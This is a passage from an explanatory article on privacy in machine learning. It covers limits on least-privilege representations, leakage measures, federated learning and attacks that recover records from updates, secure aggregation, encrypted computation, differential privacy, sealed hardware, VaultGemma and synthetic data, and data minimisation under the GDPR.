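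They also suspected that overlearning might be unavoidable for some tasks, but their evidence came from particular models and censoring methods, so a better method might have succeeded. To rule that out, Stadler and colleagues needed a precise definition of what least-privilege learning is supposed to achieve.

### Privileges as inferences

Their definition treats a privilege as the ability to infer an attribute. It compares two quantities, both measured by how much the representation improves someone's guesses. Utility is the improvement in guessing the *label*, which is the correct answer to the task:

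utility = log₂ (accuracy with the representation ÷ accuracy of always guessing the most common label)

Suppose a service detects whether people are smiling, and half of them are. If the representation allows 90% accuracy, its utility is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. One bit means the chance of a correct guess has doubled.

A first definition, which Stadler and colleagues call the *unconditional* least-privilege principle, limits the same kind of gain for every attribute other than the label. This is too strict to be useful. For example, the attribute "smiling, or photographed at exactly noon" differs from the label "smiling" only in very rare cases, so any representation that reveals the label reveals this attribute almost equally well. Their first theorem shows that if no other attribute may leak more than a certain number of bits, the representation's utility can't exceed that number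 either.

Someone who uses a service has to reveal the answer to the task and whatever others can infer from it. Stadler and colleagues call this *fundamental leakage*. For example, suppose the hospital has equal numbers of men and women, 20% of its patients develop the disease, and 90% of those are men. Anyone who knows whether a patient fell ill can guess "man" for the sick and "woman" for the healthy. These guesses are right for 90% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. That makes 66% of all patients, compared with 50% for someone who doesn't know who fell ill, and no choice of representation can prevent this.

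The final definition therefore counts only what the representation adds to the label:

leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing the attribute from representation and label ÷ chance of guessing it from the label alone)

If the hospital's representation raised the attacker's success rate at guessing a patient's sex from 66% to 80%, it would leak log₂(0.80 / 0.66), or about 0.28 bits. A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if it leaks at most γ bits about *every* attribute that depends on the input and the label. When γ = 0, the representation satisfies the principle perfectly and reveals nothing beyond what the label reveals.

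Even a perfect representation can do harm, because the definition permits all fundamental leakage. In the face dataset that Stadler and colleagues used, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of about −0.31. A person who agrees to have a service rate their attractiveness may not expect to also reveal something about their gender.

### Why useful features must leak

The main theorem assumes that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. This assumption suits the hospital, where two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. It also suits labels that depend on opinion, since one person may see a smile where another doesn't.

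Under this assumption, a representation with a utility above γ cannot satisfy the least-privilege principle with parameter γ. This means it must leak at least as many bits about some attribute as it provides about the label. The smile detector has a utility of 0.85 bits, so an attacker can guess some attribute correctly at least 1.8 times as often with the representation as with the label alone. This holds for any network and any training method.

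The proof uses a quantity called *maximal leakage*, which Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) defined in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. It is the largest gain in guessing any attribute whatsoever, and it has a surprisingly simple formula:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z | x)

P(z | x) is the probability that the phone sends output z when the input is x. For each possible output, one finds its highest probability across all inputs, then adds these probabilities together. If the phone always sends the same thing, the sum is 1 and the leakage is 0. If it sends one of two answers, and the photograph determines which, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the leakage is 1 bit. If it deliberately reverses its answer 10% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the leakage is 0.85 bits.

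The argument then has three steps:

1. For an attacker who already knows the label, the formula stays the same, except that it covers only the inputs that could have that label.
2. By assumption, every input could have every label. Knowing the label therefore excludes no inputs, and the maximal leakage is as large as it was without the label.
3. The phone computes the representation from the photograph alone, so the representation can't reveal more about the label than it reveals about the photograph. Its utility is therefore at most equal to its maximal leakage.

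The second step is counterintuitive because maximal leakage depends on which inputs are possible, not on how likely they are. A smile detector's maximal leakage therefore need not be lower for an attacker who already knows that someone is smiling.

The argument can fail without the assumption. If the input completely determines the label, the phone can send just the label and leak nothing further. For example, a date of birth determines whether someone is over 18, so an app that holds the date can send "yes" and satisfy the principle perfectly. An app that estimates age from a selfie cannot satisfy it perfectly, because two people who look the same may have different ages.

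### The attribute may be meaningless

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may be one nobody would care about. Issa and colleagues use a highly artificial attribute in their proof, and Stadler and colleagues adopt the same one.

A small example shows what such an attribute looks like. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely photographs, and the phone sends only its prediction, which is "smiling" for 500 of them and "not smiling" for the rest. The label is a human judge's opinion, which matches the prediction 90% of the time. Each photograph gets nine numbers of its own if the label matches the prediction, and one if it doesn't. The photograph's secret attribute is one of its numbers, drawn at random.

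For an attacker who knows the judge's opinion, 500 photographs have nine possible tickets each and 500 have one, which makes 5,000 equally likely tickets. The chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 5,000. If the attacker also sees the phone's prediction, only 4,500 tickets remain when it agrees with the judge, and only 500 when it doesn't. The chance of success becomes

0.9 / 4,500 + 0.1 / 500 = 2 / 5,000

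The chance of guessing a raffle ticket doubles from 0.02% to 0.04%, so the prediction leaks one bit beyond the label. This is more than the 0.85 bits the theorem requires, but such a small increase in the chance of a correct guess harms nobody.

Making the phone more accurate doesn't remove the leak. If the judge agrees with it 99.9% of the time, each photograph needs 999 tickets for the cases where they agree, and the attacker's chance rises from 1 in 500,000 to 2 in 500,000. The leakage is still one bit, though the attribute is even more obscure. If the judge always agreed, the photograph would determine the label and the leakage would drop to zero. The theorem therefore applies equally to a label that is wrong once in a billion cases and one that is wrong once in ten.

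The example also shows that sending only the predicted label violates the perfect version of the principle. Under the assumption, only constant or completely random outputs satisfy that version. This conclusion depends on treating the judge's opinion as the answer people agree to reveal. Users of a smile detector have arguably agreed to reveal the detector's own answer, right or wrong. The photograph determines that answer, so under this reading the phone could send it and leak nothing else.

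Sending only the model's answer from the phone is a good solution where possible, but the phone then has to run the entire model. Companies split models between the phone and the cloud partly because much of the computation is easier to run in the cloud. A bank checking a customer's identity may also be unwilling to trust an answer calculated on the customer's own phone.

The theorem gives a lower limit on the worst leak but no upper limit. Issa and colleagues prove an upper limit based on the size of the output. An output with *k* possible values leaks at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer leaks at most one. An attacker who could guess an attribute correctly 1% of the time without the answer can guess it at most 2% of the time with it. One bit can still be serious if the attribute has only two values, because it can raise the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 100%.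 But a provider that receives a yes or no can't also get the person's race, age and identity from it. For a representation of 256 numbers, the limit is too high to be useful, since the representation could in principle leak 256 bits even with each number rounded to a 0 or a 1.

### Ordinary attributes leak too

Stadler and colleagues tested whether less artificial attributes leak, using 13,143 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling", "pale skin" and "oval face". They chose 12 attributes, mostly matters of opinion, so that their assumption was plausible. They used each attribute as the task with each of the others as the attacker's target, and repeated every experiment five times.

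The attacker received a fifth of the photographs with all their labels. One version saw only the correct label for the task and guessed the other label that most often occurred with it. Its success rate measured fundamental leakage. A second version also saw the last layer's representation and used it to train a *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees. The difference between the two success rates measured the additional leakage from the representation.

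For every task, the representation revealed more information about at least one other attribute than about the task itself. A model trained to detect smiles revealed whether the person was white. One trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender, and one trained to recognise heavy make-up revealed whether the person had pale skin.

Stadler and colleagues then censored the attribute that leaked most in each model. Its leakage fell, but every model still leaked more information about some other attribute than it provided about its task. Hiding one attribute could even increase the leakage of another, an effect they compare to whack-a-mole. They found the same pattern in a different network, representations from other layers, updates sent during training, and a table of 5.2 million Texas hospital records. On census data, with a different censoring method, the representation leaked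 more information about two of the four sensitive attributes than it provided about the task.

These results are more worrying than the theorem, which could have been true even if only raffle tickets leaked. But leakage above utility doesn't necessarily mean a serious loss of privacy, because utility measures improvement over guessing and can be small even for an accurate model. If 80% of the people in the photographs are smiling, a detector that is right 90% of the time has a utility of only log₂(0.9 / 0.8), or 0.17 bits. The leakage of another attribute exceeds that if the attacker's success rate rises by more than an eighth, for instance from 60% to 68%. The absolute improvement in the attacker's success rate is a better guide to harm.

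### The information bottleneck

Least-privilege learning is closely related to the *information bottleneck*, an older method for finding short representations that keep what is useful for a task. The method looks for a representation Z of the input X that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β × I(Z;X)

where Y is the label, and I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping information about the label, and the second penalises keeping information about the input. A larger β makes the representation forget more.

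One of the censoring methods that Song and Shmatikov tested adds a third term to penalise information about a chosen attribute. It usually hid the attribute better than the adversarial method. On the photographs of 500 people, it cut the attacker's success at identifying them from 34% to 11%. It also better resisted Song and Shmatikov's reconstruction attack, which they credit to the penalty on information about the input as a whole, since that penalty also covers attributes that nobody has listed. The method usually reduced accuracy on the task further.

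A variant called the *conditional entropy bottleneck* comes even closer to the least-privilege principle. It penalises I(X;Z|Y), the information about the input that remains in the representation once the label is known. Stadler and colleagues note that this penalty is zero exactly when their own measure of leakage is zero. Otherwise, the two values can differ greatly.

When the smile detector's prediction agrees with the judge 90% of the time, the prediction carries 0.47 bits on average beyond the label. At 99.9% agreement, it carries only 0.011 bits. The average measure approaches zero as agreement approaches 100%, while maximal leakage stays at one bit. By the average measure, sending only the prediction of an accurate detector therefore comes very close to least privilege.

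But averages can also hide serious leaks. Issa and colleagues discuss an example with a secret key, here 64 bits long. One system reveals the entire key an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the first nine bits. Mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second, so by that measure the system that sometimes reveals the whole key is slightly safer. Maximal leakage is about 61 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second.

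The appropriate measure depends on the harm. An average is reasonable for a smile detector, whose errors are of little use to anyone. An average would be a poor choice for a medical representation that reveals little about most patients but reveals a rare genetic condition in the few who have it.

As a compromise, Stadler and colleagues suggest keeping the worst-case measure but applying it only to attributes that an attacker could efficiently identify. This would probably exclude the raffle tickets while still covering race and gender. They haven't worked out what trade-off would follow, and the compromise would no longer fulfil the original promise that nothing else leaks.

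### No escape from differential privacy

Melis and colleagues had hoped that least-privilege learning would be a more practical alternative to differential privacy, which adds noise to hide each person's contribution. In their experiments with at most 30 participants, differential privacy added so much noise that a gender classifier learned nothing useful.

In *local* differential privacy, the phone adds the noise before sending anything. Stadler and colleagues' version requires that, for any two inputs, the probability of a given output under one is at most 2^ε times its probability under the other. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. This limit on the ratio keeps the sum in the formula for maximal leakage from exceeding 2^ε, so a phone that satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε also satisfies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε.

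However, the theorem then applies to it too, and the utility can't exceed ε bits. Stadler and colleagues conclude that least-privilege learning offers no better trade-off than differential privacy. They are right about the upper limit on utility, which has the same form for both, but at the same numerical setting the least-privilege principle can require much less noise. Suppose both parameters are 0.85 bits and the phone sends a yes-or-no answer that it sometimes reverses. The phone can send its true answer 90% of the time under the least-privilege principle, but only 64% of the time under local differential privacy.

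The lower noise comes with a weaker guarantee. The least-privilege principle limits an attacker's success on average over the population, whereas local differential privacy limits what any output can reveal about any individual. An organisation that wants the stronger guarantee still has to accept lower accuracy.

### Hiding one attribute at a time

The theorem doesn't rule out hiding one particular attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a single attribute can be erased perfectly under fairly mild conditions, and calculates how much other information can survive.

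Suppose a dataset has 1,024 equally common faces, 512 of men and 512 of women. Identifying one face takes 10 bits, and gender accounts for one of them. An erasure function could pair each man with a woman and give both the same code. The code reveals nothing about gender and still carries 9 bits about the face, the most that any function can keep while hiding gender. Concept erasure has almost the opposite aim to least-privilege learning, because it tries to preserve everything except gender so that the result is useful for many tasks. The 9 remaining bits may include information about race, age and health.

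Real data do not always allow such pairings, and the best possible result may fall below the limit. In controlled tests, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* finds that existing methods either left significant information about the attribute or destroyed all the useful information. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the representation must reveal nothing about one fixed attribute and stay within a size limit.

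Pairing wouldn't work for an identity check, because the system couldn't tell the two people in a pair apart. More generally, *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) proves that hiding gender in a face representation always reduces recognition accuracy. Each person's gender is the same in every photograph in the paper's data, so a representation that identifies someone with certainty must also determine their gender.

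In practice, the drawbacks depend on the method. TEMPER transforms representations that a recognition system has already produced, so nobody has to enrol again. It trains the transformation against a network trained to predict gender, and keeps the representations of different photographs of the same person close together. It also trains that network on older versions of the representations, so that gender information can't shift into a form the network no longer detects.

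Öztürk and colleagues compared TEMPER with ten earlier methods, using the strongest of four types of attacker. When they limited the attacker's accuracy in predicting gender to 52.5%, close to chance, TEMPER still recognised 82.4% of genuine matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. At that rate, a system would reject more than one in six genuine customers. A bank might accept this for a convenience feature with a password as backup, but the system would be hard to use on its own.

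The same approach works to some extent for text. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a method that targets noise at the information a user wants to hide. In one test, it reduced leakage from 60% to 19% with a utility score of 65%. Methods with untargeted noise hid less and had a utility score of 60%.

All these methods require someone to decide which attributes matter. This is a weakness, but it also makes the goal achievable. A company can choose the attributes by considering who might receive the data and what they could do with it. Stadler and colleagues recommend a similar approach to fundamental leakage. A provider can't list every attribute that its answers reveal, so it should measure leakage of the particularly sensitive ones and tell users what it finds.

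The protection also depends on what data the attacker already has. In the TEMPER tests, the attacker had never seen the people whose gender it was trying to infer. An attacker with another photograph of the same person, labelled with their gender, can run it through the same system and look for a match. Hiding gender in the representation doesn't prevent this, because the system is built to match photographs of the same person.

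## Training without handing over raw data

Converting a record into a representation before sending it gives only partial protection. Stadler and colleagues proved that a useful representation generally reveals more than its task requires. An organisation can also try to train a model without reading anyone's records. The records can stay on people's devices or reach the organisation encrypted. People can add random noise to their answers, or the organisation can share artificial records in place of real ones. These techniques hide data from different recipients, so the hospital has to decide whom it wants to hide the data from before it picks one.

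### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, the model goes to the data. Google researchers proposed it for tasks such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard, where the training data are everything people type, including passwords and private messages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, describe a round of training:

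1. The server picks some of the available phones at random and sends them the model's current parameters.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data.
3. Each phone sends back an *update*, the change in the parameters.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to phones with more data, and applies the result to the model.

Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and local training changes one parameter by 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 respectively. The server weights each change by the phone's share of the examples, so it changes the parameter by 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.02. It then starts the next round with other phones.

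Federated learning moves much of the work of training to the phones, which typically take part only while they are charging and on wi-fi. The server never receives the messages, so a thief who copies its database won't find them there. But the server does see each phone's update. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update can't contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less. Even so, an update can reveal a lot about what a person types. In a simple model with separate parameters for each word, only the parameters for words the person typed will change, so the update shows which words they typed.

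An update can also reveal whole records. A neuron in a network's first layer multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive. When the network trains on one record, the constant changes by some factor, and each weight changes by that factor times the attribute's value. Suppose a patient is 52 and has a blood pressure of 140, and the factor is 0.01. The constant changes by 0.01, and the two weights change by 0.52 and 1.40. The server divides each weight's change by the constant's change and gets 52 and 140.

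When a device trains on a batch of records, the records' contributions to the update add up, so the division works only for neurons that respond to a single record. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovers those records first and subtracts their contributions from the update. Some other neurons then have only one record left, so the attack can recover those records too, and it keeps repeating these steps. From a single update, it recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, and all 64 records in a batch from a table.

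The server could do this just by looking at what it received, without tampering with the model. The attack requires a first layer that connects every input to every neuron, and a device that reports after a single training step. A small network for the hospital's patient table could easily meet both conditions.

### Hiding each update in a sum

The server needs only the total of the updates, so the phones can hide the individual ones. *Secure aggregation* hides them with random numbers that cancel out in the total. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

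Suppose three phones hold the values 5, 8 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 118 becomes 18 and −11 becomes 89.

| Phone | Value | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40, +73 | 18 |
| B | 8 | −40, +21 | 89 |
| C | 2 | −73, −21 | 8 |

The server adds 18, 89 and 8 to get 115, which wraps around to 15, the correct total. Each number it receives looks random by itself.

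Phones often lose their connection, and a missing phone's masks then fail to cancel. Each phone therefore splits its secrets into pieces and distributes them among the others, so that a large enough group can reconstruct its masks if it goes missing. But if a phone's message is merely late, the server may already have asked the others for that phone's masks, and it can then uncover the phone's value. To prevent this, each phone also adds a second, private mask. The others will help remove either a phone's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

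The protocol works even if a third of the phones drop out. With 1,024 phones and about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. The server can still learn that somebody in the group typed an unusual word, but not who. The protection also depends on the server passing the phones' real encryption keys to one another at the start, because it could substitute its own.

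The phones have to stay online for several exchanges, which has limited the use of such protocols, according to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026). Google's newer protocol needs only one message from each phone that contributes data. Small committees of phones then help the server decrypt the total, with noise already added. Google is using the protocol to measure how well the classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that protects users from unwanted content.

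Even an average of everyone's updates can reveal individual records. Every participant in federated learning receives the model before and after a round, so it can calculate the average update and subtract its own contribution. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that uses the remainder. The attacker generates likely sentences, checks whether the effect of each one is present in the remainder, subtracts the effects of those it confirms, and repeats. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the attack uses only the average that every participant receives.

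For these reasons, *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) calls basic federated learning an "incomplete privacy story". The system also has to hide the individual updates and limit what their sum reveals about any one person.

### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a provider calculate with numbers it can't read. As a toy example, suppose a patient wants the provider to add two blood pressure readings, 120 and 130. The patient adds one secret number, 7,431, to the first reading and another, 2,208, to the second, then sends the results, 7,551 and 2,338. The provider returns their sum, 9,889. The patient subtracts the sum of the secret numbers, 9,639, and gets 250.

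Real schemes are far more complicated. *Fully* homomorphic encryption supports multiplication as well as addition, and programmers can build or approximate almost any calculation from these two operations. However, the approximations require a lot of computation. According to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026), most of the computation in running a language model normally goes into multiplying by the model's weights. Under encryption, that step takes comparatively little, and most of the computation goes into steps that involve exponentials, division or square roots.

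The time needed to run a finished model on encrypted input is falling quickly. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Processing the prompt took 366 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. Two months later, in *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on the same type of processor, and 25.3 seconds on eight of them. Processing an unencrypted prompt of this length takes a fraction of a second.

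In Fan's system, the provider sees the length of the prompt but not its content, and only the user can decrypt the answer. This protects the user against a curious provider only if the provider follows the protocol.

Training is much harder. Staab and colleagues report that fully encrypted training still works only for simple models, such as logistic regression and shallow networks. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates that adjusting one layer of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters takes about 100 seconds and 1.9 gigabytes of traffic per example in each training step. For the hospital, one pass through 10,000 patients' records would take nearly 12 days and 19 terabytes of traffic to adjust that single layer. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a smaller model.

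*Multi-party computation* divides the data among several computers. A hospital could split a reading of 120 into the random-looking shares 743 and 377, which add up to 120 if arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, and send them to two different companies. The companies calculate with their shares and exchange intermediate results, but neither learns the reading unless they collude and add their shares. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that this kind of computation made small neural networks 50 to 200 times slower, even without counting network delays.

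Encrypted training doesn't stop the finished model from leaking personal data. The ICO gives two examples of *model inversion*, an attack that works backwards from a model's outputs. In one, attackers who knew some demographic facts about people in the training data could infer those people's genetic markers from a model that predicted the correct dose of a blood thinner. In the other, attackers submitted random faces to a facial recognition system and used its confidence scores to reconstruct the faces it had learned. Human reviewers could match the reconstructions to the right people with 95% accuracy.

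### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what the result of a calculation can reveal about any one person. An algorithm A satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in a single record, and any set of outputs O,

P(A(X) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(X′) ∈ O) + δ

Here P means probability. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output is equally likely whatever a person's record contains, so it reveals nothing about that record, but it is also useless. As ε grows, the output can depend more on each record. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. (Stadler and colleagues use powers of 2 where this definition uses powers of e, so their ε is in different units.)

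The guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. If a model learns from other patients that smokers tend to develop a disease, anyone can apply that finding to a smoker who was never in the data.

In *central* differential privacy, a trusted collector gathers the true data and adds noise during the calculation, which protects people only against those who see the result. In *local* differential privacy, people add noise to their own data before handing it over, so they don't have to trust the collector either.

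*Randomised response* is the simplest local method. Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its patients have used illegal drugs. Each patient gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise, without revealing which. A patient who has used drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the method satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and δ = 0.

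No single answer proves much. If 1% of patients use drugs, someone who says "yes" still has only about a 3% chance of being a user. But the hospital can estimate the overall share. If the true share is s, the share of "yes" answers will be about

¾ × s + ¼ × (1 − s) = ¼ + s/2

The hospital therefore subtracts 1/4 from the share of "yes" answers and doubles the result. If 45% of patients say "yes", the estimate is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 40%.

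The doubling also doubles any random error. If half of all patients use drugs, half of the answers are "yes" with or without the randomisation, so before the doubling, the share of "yes" answers varies equally from sample to sample in both cases. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the hospital needs 2² = 4 times as many people to match the precision it would get without randomisation.

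More generally, if people tell the truth with probability p, the hospital needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many. This table shows how many it needs to estimate a share of 50% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence:

| Chance of a true answer | ε | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 1,070 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1,670 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 4,270 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 26,700 |

Rare attributes are even harder to estimate. If only 1% of patients use drugs, truthful answers vary little from sample to sample, but randomised answers vary a lot. With a 75% chance of a true answer, the hospital then needs about 77 times as many people to match the precision of truthful answers.

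A trusted collector can do much better by asking 1,070 people for their true answers and adding noise only to the published total. With ε = ln 3, the standard method typically adds noise of about 1.3 people, or 0.12 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. But the collector then holds 1,070 true answers about drug use, which a thief or a dishonest employee could take.

Protecting each person more can therefore mean collecting data from more people, which conflicts with record reduction. For randomised response, the conflict is arguably superficial. The 3,200 extra people give answers they can plausibly deny, and 4,270 such answers may well be less intrusive than 1,070 true ones, although counting records alone would suggest the opposite. The conflict is more serious when a hospital trains a model with central differential privacy, because any extra patients hand over their true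 records. Staab and colleagues point out that this exposes those patients to more risk from the hospital's database in order to reduce everyone's risk from the model. Dropping irrelevant attributes can ease the problem, since it makes training with noise more efficient.

### Sending the data to sealed hardware

Until recently, Google's engineers avoided uploading what people typed on their phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Google system in which phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form.

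The system relies on *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the computer's operator can't read. They can also produce a cryptographic fingerprint of the software they are running. Before uploading anything, a phone checks a public log to confirm that Google has published the program that will process the data. It then encrypts the data for use by that program only. A separate key service, also in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs with the right fingerprint, and the keys expire after a set time.

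In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) had announced a similar system, but it finds new words that people type, while the newer one trains models. InfoQ (2025) reported that the earlier system adds noise inside the sealed hardware before identifying the frequent words. One reason for moving away from ordinary federated learning is that outsiders can check what happens to the data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) acknowledges that the ordinary approach offers little means of verifying what the server does.

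The new system also uses data from more people. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model the old way, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed, because the server favoured phones that were often available and others failed to finish their tasks. With the new system, Google collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used the data from all of them.

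Having more phones to draw on reduces the noise needed for each one. Differential privacy needs more noise if the same person's data can influence many rounds of training. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system could use one phone's data up to eight times. The new system had 11.8 million uploads before training started, so it could spread them evenly and use each at most three times. It needed a little over half as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

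Daly and colleagues then tested the English model on Google's users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model's privacy budget, a measure of how much the training can reveal about one device, was a third of the existing model's. People typed equally fast with both models and corrected their suggestions about equally often. Training took three weeks, down from two months.

So far, Google has trained only small models this way, with up to 10 million parameters. The hardware is also vulnerable. Gascón and Raykova note that researchers regularly find *side channels*, ways of working out what a sealed program is doing from traces such as its timing, and expect more to be found. Their system therefore adds secure aggregation, which keeps individual data encrypted even if the hardware's protection fails.

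### A language model trained with noise

In *VaultGemma*, Google trained a language model with 1 billion parameters using differential privacy throughout. At each step, the software calculates each example's effect on the parameters separately, reduces any effect that exceeds a limit, and adds noise to the total. Calculating the effects separately takes considerably more memory and time than ordinary training, according to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Google used about 518,000 examples per step so that the noise would be small compared with the total.

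In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe their model as the largest language model with public parameters to be trained with differential privacy from the start. To test for memorisation, they gave it the first 50 tokens of each of roughly a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised some of its training data.

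The noise made the model much less capable. These are its scores, in per cent, next to those of an ordinary model of the same size and of GPT-2, an older model:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

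VaultGemma's developers estimate that it is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The large gap in general knowledge is unsurprising, because noise that hides any single passage also makes it harder to learn a fact that only a few passages mention.

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. Leaving δ aside, one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If someone's writing fills ten sequences, the limit rises to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection. The actual risk is probably far lower, as the memorisation test suggests. But people who write a lot online, or who are discussed on many pages, have much weaker formal protection than they would if ε = 2 applied to each person.

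Many companies add noise only when they adapt an existing model to their own data. This takes less compute than adding noise throughout training, but it protects only the data used in the adaptation, and anything the model memorised earlier remains in it.

### Synthetic data

A hospital could also give the provider *synthetic* records. These artificial records resemble the originals, but none is meant to describe an actual patient. EU law already requires organisations to consider synthetic data before they use sensitive attributes to test for bias.

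Synthetic patient records are useful only if they show the same patterns as the hospital's real population, such as a lung disease being common among older smokers. The generator can learn these patterns only from real data, so the hospital usually collects full records and trains the generator on them. Synthetic data can then protect patients against the provider and anyone later in the chain, but not against the hospital or someone who breaks into its database.

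The generator may also memorise its training data. Suppose only three of the hospital's patients have a certain rare disease. A powerful generator may reproduce their records almost exactly, and the synthetic data will then reveal information about real patients. Staab and colleagues warn that memorisation is worse when the training set is small, so a hospital that limits the number of records it collects may produce less private synthetic data. They note that synthetic data carry no formal privacy guarantee unless the generator's training includes differential privacy.

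Several hospitals can create artificial records together without pooling their real ones if the generator needs only totals. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), each participant calculates sums that describe the averages and correlations in its own data, separately for each category, such as sick and healthy patients. Secure aggregation combines these sums, and the system adds noise. The server then draws artificial records that fit the noisy totals. It can draw any number of records without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it doesn't use the real data again. But patterns the totals don't capture will be missing from the artificial records.

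### Limited exposure and unexamined purposes

McMahan and colleagues presented federated learning as a direct application of data minimisation. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) makes this claim more fully, dividing data minimisation into collecting only what a specific computation needs, combining people's data as early as possible, restricting access at every stage, and deleting data quickly. It describes these practices as "perhaps best embodied" in federated learning and analytics.

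The claim is convincing for access and storage. These techniques also matter for the necessity test. If several hospitals can train an equally good model without pooling their records, it is hard to argue that they need a central database.

The objection to all these techniques is that they don't address whether the computation should be done at all. A keyboard company could use federated learning, secure aggregation and noise to train a model that detects pregnancy from what people type, and every step would work just as it does for predicting the next word. Similarly, SNCF Connect didn't need its customers' titles to sell them train tickets, and encrypting the titles wouldn't have changed that.

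*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes between *what* an organisation computes from people's data and *how* it does so, including who can see the intermediate results. Encryption and sealed hardware address the *how*, and differential privacy addresses the *what* by limiting how much the result can reveal about a person. None of these techniques establishes that the organisation has a good reason to compute the result. Under the GDPR, a controller must establish its purpose first, and it can't make up for skipping that step with cryptography.

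Google's sealed hardware partly supports purpose limitation, because phones release their data only to programs that Google has already published. Google can't later get the keys to run a different program on the same data. But a published program shows how Google trains a model, not what it will do with the model afterwards. Developers can also keep part of the processing of each person's data secret, as long as this doesn't affect the privacy guarantee.

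The same system shows how hard it is to measure minimisation by a single number. Google collected data from twice as many phones as with the old method, and it now takes the training data themselves instead of updates. But its own engineers can't read the data, and the results reveal less about each person. The GDPR's rule on default settings covers both the amount of data and the number of people who can access them, but it doesn't specify how far reducing one can make up for increasing the other.

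## Web-scale data for general-purpose models

Google knew that it was building a keyboard model before it collected any data from phones. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, wants it to translate contracts, explain rashes, write wedding speeches and do tasks that customers have not yet thought of. To train it, the developer copies a large part of the public web, including what people have written about themselves and one another.

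Data minimisation is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, because their purpose is so open-ended that almost any text might be useful. The people in the text also have no dealings with the developer, so they can't switch off a setting or leave a question blank, and most never learn that the developer has their data.

### No single page is necessary

The hospital can use a learning curve to see when more records stop improving its disease model. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, each with its own curve, and a page that adds nothing for one use may help with another. For example, a forum thread about repairing a 1980s tractor is no help with most questions but very useful for a few.

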